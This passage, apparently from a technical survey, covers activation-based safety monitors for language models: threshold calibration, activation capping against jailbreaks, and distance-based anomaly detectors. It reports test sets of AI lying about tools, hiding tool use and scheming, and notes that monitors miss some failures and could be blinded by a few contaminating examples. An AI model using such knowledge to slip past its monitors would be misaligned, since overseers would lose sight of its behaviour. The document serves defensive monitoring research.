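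A threshold set at the 99th percentile over all tokens flags the first token of every text when texts are 200 tokens long. First tokens then make up 0.5% of the data, so including them raises the percentile only from 2.33 to 2.57. In texts of fewer than 100 tokens, first tokens make up more than 1% of the data, and the percentile becomes 1,000.

Combining tokens into one score doesn't necessarily solve this. One token in each text has an activation of about 1,000, so the maximum over tokens is about the same for every text, normal or not. That token raises the mean by 10 in a text of 100 tokens and by 2 in a text of 500, so the mean mostly measures length. The 95th percentile within each text barely changes, since only one token is affected.

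The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token, both when setting the threshold and when using it. This loses no information about the rest of the text, because the first token's activations cannot depend on what follows. Activations at periods and line breaks do depend on some earlier text, so a separate threshold for them may be better than excluding them.

Normalizing activations does not fully solve the problem of massive values. In the 200-token example, these values inflate the unit's standard deviation to about 70, so an abnormal token with a value of 10 scores only 0.07 after standardization. Using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead puts that token about 15 MADs from the median, where it is easy to see, but the first token is still about 1,500 MADs away. Robust scaling therefore works best when the first position is also excluded.

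Another option is to divide each token's activations by their root mean square, as many language models do between layers. With 4,096 units, this caps every value at 64, the square root of 4,096. The first token's massive value falls from 1,000 to just under 64, still far above ordinary values. Monitors that measure activations along a direction instead of in a single unit have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the direction gives the massive unit a weight of 0.01, the original value of 1,000 adds 10 to the first token's reading.

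### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Some researchers use thresholds on language-model activations to change the model's behavior rather than to raise an alarm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Assistant Axis* to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded each model's activations as it answered 240 questions in each role. They also recorded its answers to the same questions when it behaved normally.

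The Assistant Axis is a direction in a layer's activations. Lu and colleagues found it by averaging the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracting the mean for fully role-played responses from the mean for normal ones. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving like the Assistant, and a low one means it has moved toward another character.

Their intervention, activation capping, raises low projections to a minimum τ. If h is the vector of activations at one token and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the update is

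$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. With τ = 5 and a projection of 3, the minimum is −2, so the update adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. With a projection of 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Despite its name, this kind of capping therefore sets a floor, whereas ReAct sets a ceiling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses separate formulas for the two and calls them a floor and a cap.

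Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses. Only some of these were in-distribution, because the set combined normal Assistant responses with responses in which the model had taken on other identities. The paper describes only 1,200 normal responses, the same number as for each role. Anthropic's summary of the work describes the range as that of "typical Assistant behavior", which suggests a more purely in-distribution calibration set than the one in the paper. Because the percentile depends on the mix, adding more unusual roles would move τ even if the Assistant's own behavior stayed the same.

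The share of calibration responses below the floor also depends on which end of the axis Lu and colleagues counted from. The 25th percentile would leave a quarter of the responses below the floor if they counted from the low end, and about three quarters if they counted from the high end, where the Assistant is. They say that the average Assistant response lies near the 25th percentile, and in a related experiment they describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th. Both statements would make sense if they counted from the high end.

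They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in different ranges of layers, and had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings used the 25th percentile in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, and in layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80. They also tried capping along the direction of greatest variation among the roles, but this reduced harmful responses less.

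The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training by telling it to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%.

Lu and colleagues found no overall loss of capability on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved scores. They compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They chose the percentile and layers using these benchmarks and the jailbreaks, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse, and a developer with only normal data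 could not have made this choice.

### Why the floor would make a poor alarm

Since the floor lies near the average Assistant response, an alarm at the same value would flag roughly half of normal responses if they spread evenly around that average. Such a floor can still work for capping because the size of the change depends on how far the projection falls below it. With a floor of 5, capping moves a projection of 4.9 by only 0.1, while an alarm would flag 4.9 and −20 alike. ReAct's clipping at the 90th percentile is acceptable for the same reason. The drawback of capping is any loss of quality in the responses, whereas an alarm requires someone to review the normal responses it flags.

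Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's normal activations in 31 languages. Only English had an average projection above the floor calibrated on English. Capping at that floor would therefore alter the model's normal behavior in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language. Their prompts were machine translations that no person had checked, which may account for part of the difference.

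A developer could flag responses whose projection onto the axis falls below a low percentile, such as the 1st, of projections from normal responses alone. The validation conversations would need to cover more than routine tasks. Lu and colleagues found that the models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding, but drifted away when simulated users discussed emotional problems or AI consciousness, even without any attempt at a jailbreak.

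A low projection doesn't necessarily mean the model will cause harm. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as a demon. Across roles, the projection correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers to a later request (0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude). An alarm on this axis would detect unusual characters more reliably than dangerous ones.

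### Alarm thresholds from harmless text

Feng and colleagues set an alarm threshold in the way a developer with harmless data would. They fitted a multivariate bell curve, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the last hidden layer's activations on safe conversations. The score of a new conversation is its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its activations h lie from the mean relative to the normal spread in each direction:

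$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

They added a multiple of this distance to the score of a guard model, a classifier trained on labeled safe and unsafe conversations. The combined detector therefore used unsafe examples, but none of the kinds of failure in the main tests. They set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 safe conversations similar to the training data scored above it. The table gives the share of each test set flagged by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

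| Test set | Guard model alone | Guard model with activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

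The activation distance improved detection of every kind of failure, but three of the seven still went almost undetected. The last row shows false alarms. The threshold that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations flagged nearly all of the harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili. This may be appropriate if the monitor is meant to send unfamiliar text to a human, but this monitor could not be used for a service with Swahili-speaking customers.

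Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the bell curve reduced these false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss of average detection. A simple model of this effect assumes that all Swahili conversations are displaced from the mean in the same direction. If they make up a share f of the training data, they increase the variance in that direction, which limits the displacement's contribution to the squared distance to at most about 1/f. With 20 among 40,000 conversations, the limit is 2,000, which is below the typical squared distances in the experiment of 2,500 to 10,000 (distances of 50 to 100). Likewise, 20 unsafe conversations of one kind in the training data could hide that kind of failure from the detector. A percentile threshold does not prevent this, because the contaminants change the score itself.

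In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors from safe data alone, using about 206,000 examples for each of six language models. They converted the activations at the last token of each response into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and grouped similar safe responses into clusters. One detector measures a response's distance to the nearest cluster center. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 26% to 68% of unsafe responses, depending on the model. A simple classifier trained on labeled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%.

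The detectors performed worse on new kinds of harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added two such collections to the test, the distance detector's AUROC fell to between 27% and 75%, and was below 50%, worse than chance, for three of the six models. The false alarm rate on harmless text ranged from 12% to 92%. Adjusting the scores separately in each cluster reduced this rate to at most 4.1%, but required 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the detector no longer relied on familiar safe data alone.

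*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to models that read both text and images. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer on safe and unsafe requests. They then trained a second network to reproduce the classifiers' outputs on safe requests, and used its reconstruction error as the score. The full method's average AUROC was 99.99% on jailbreaks absent from training. A simpler version, which raised an alarm if any layer exceeded its own threshold, had an AUROC between 71% and 88%. When the harmless test requests were replaced with a different collection, the full method's AUROC fell to between 97% and 98%, a much smaller drop than Chen and colleagues found.

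In its agent experiment, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set a threshold using safe attempts and measured its false alarm rate on new tasks. For a 10% target, the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases, which should have kept the false alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, the last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the calibration cases probably didn't represent the new tasks.
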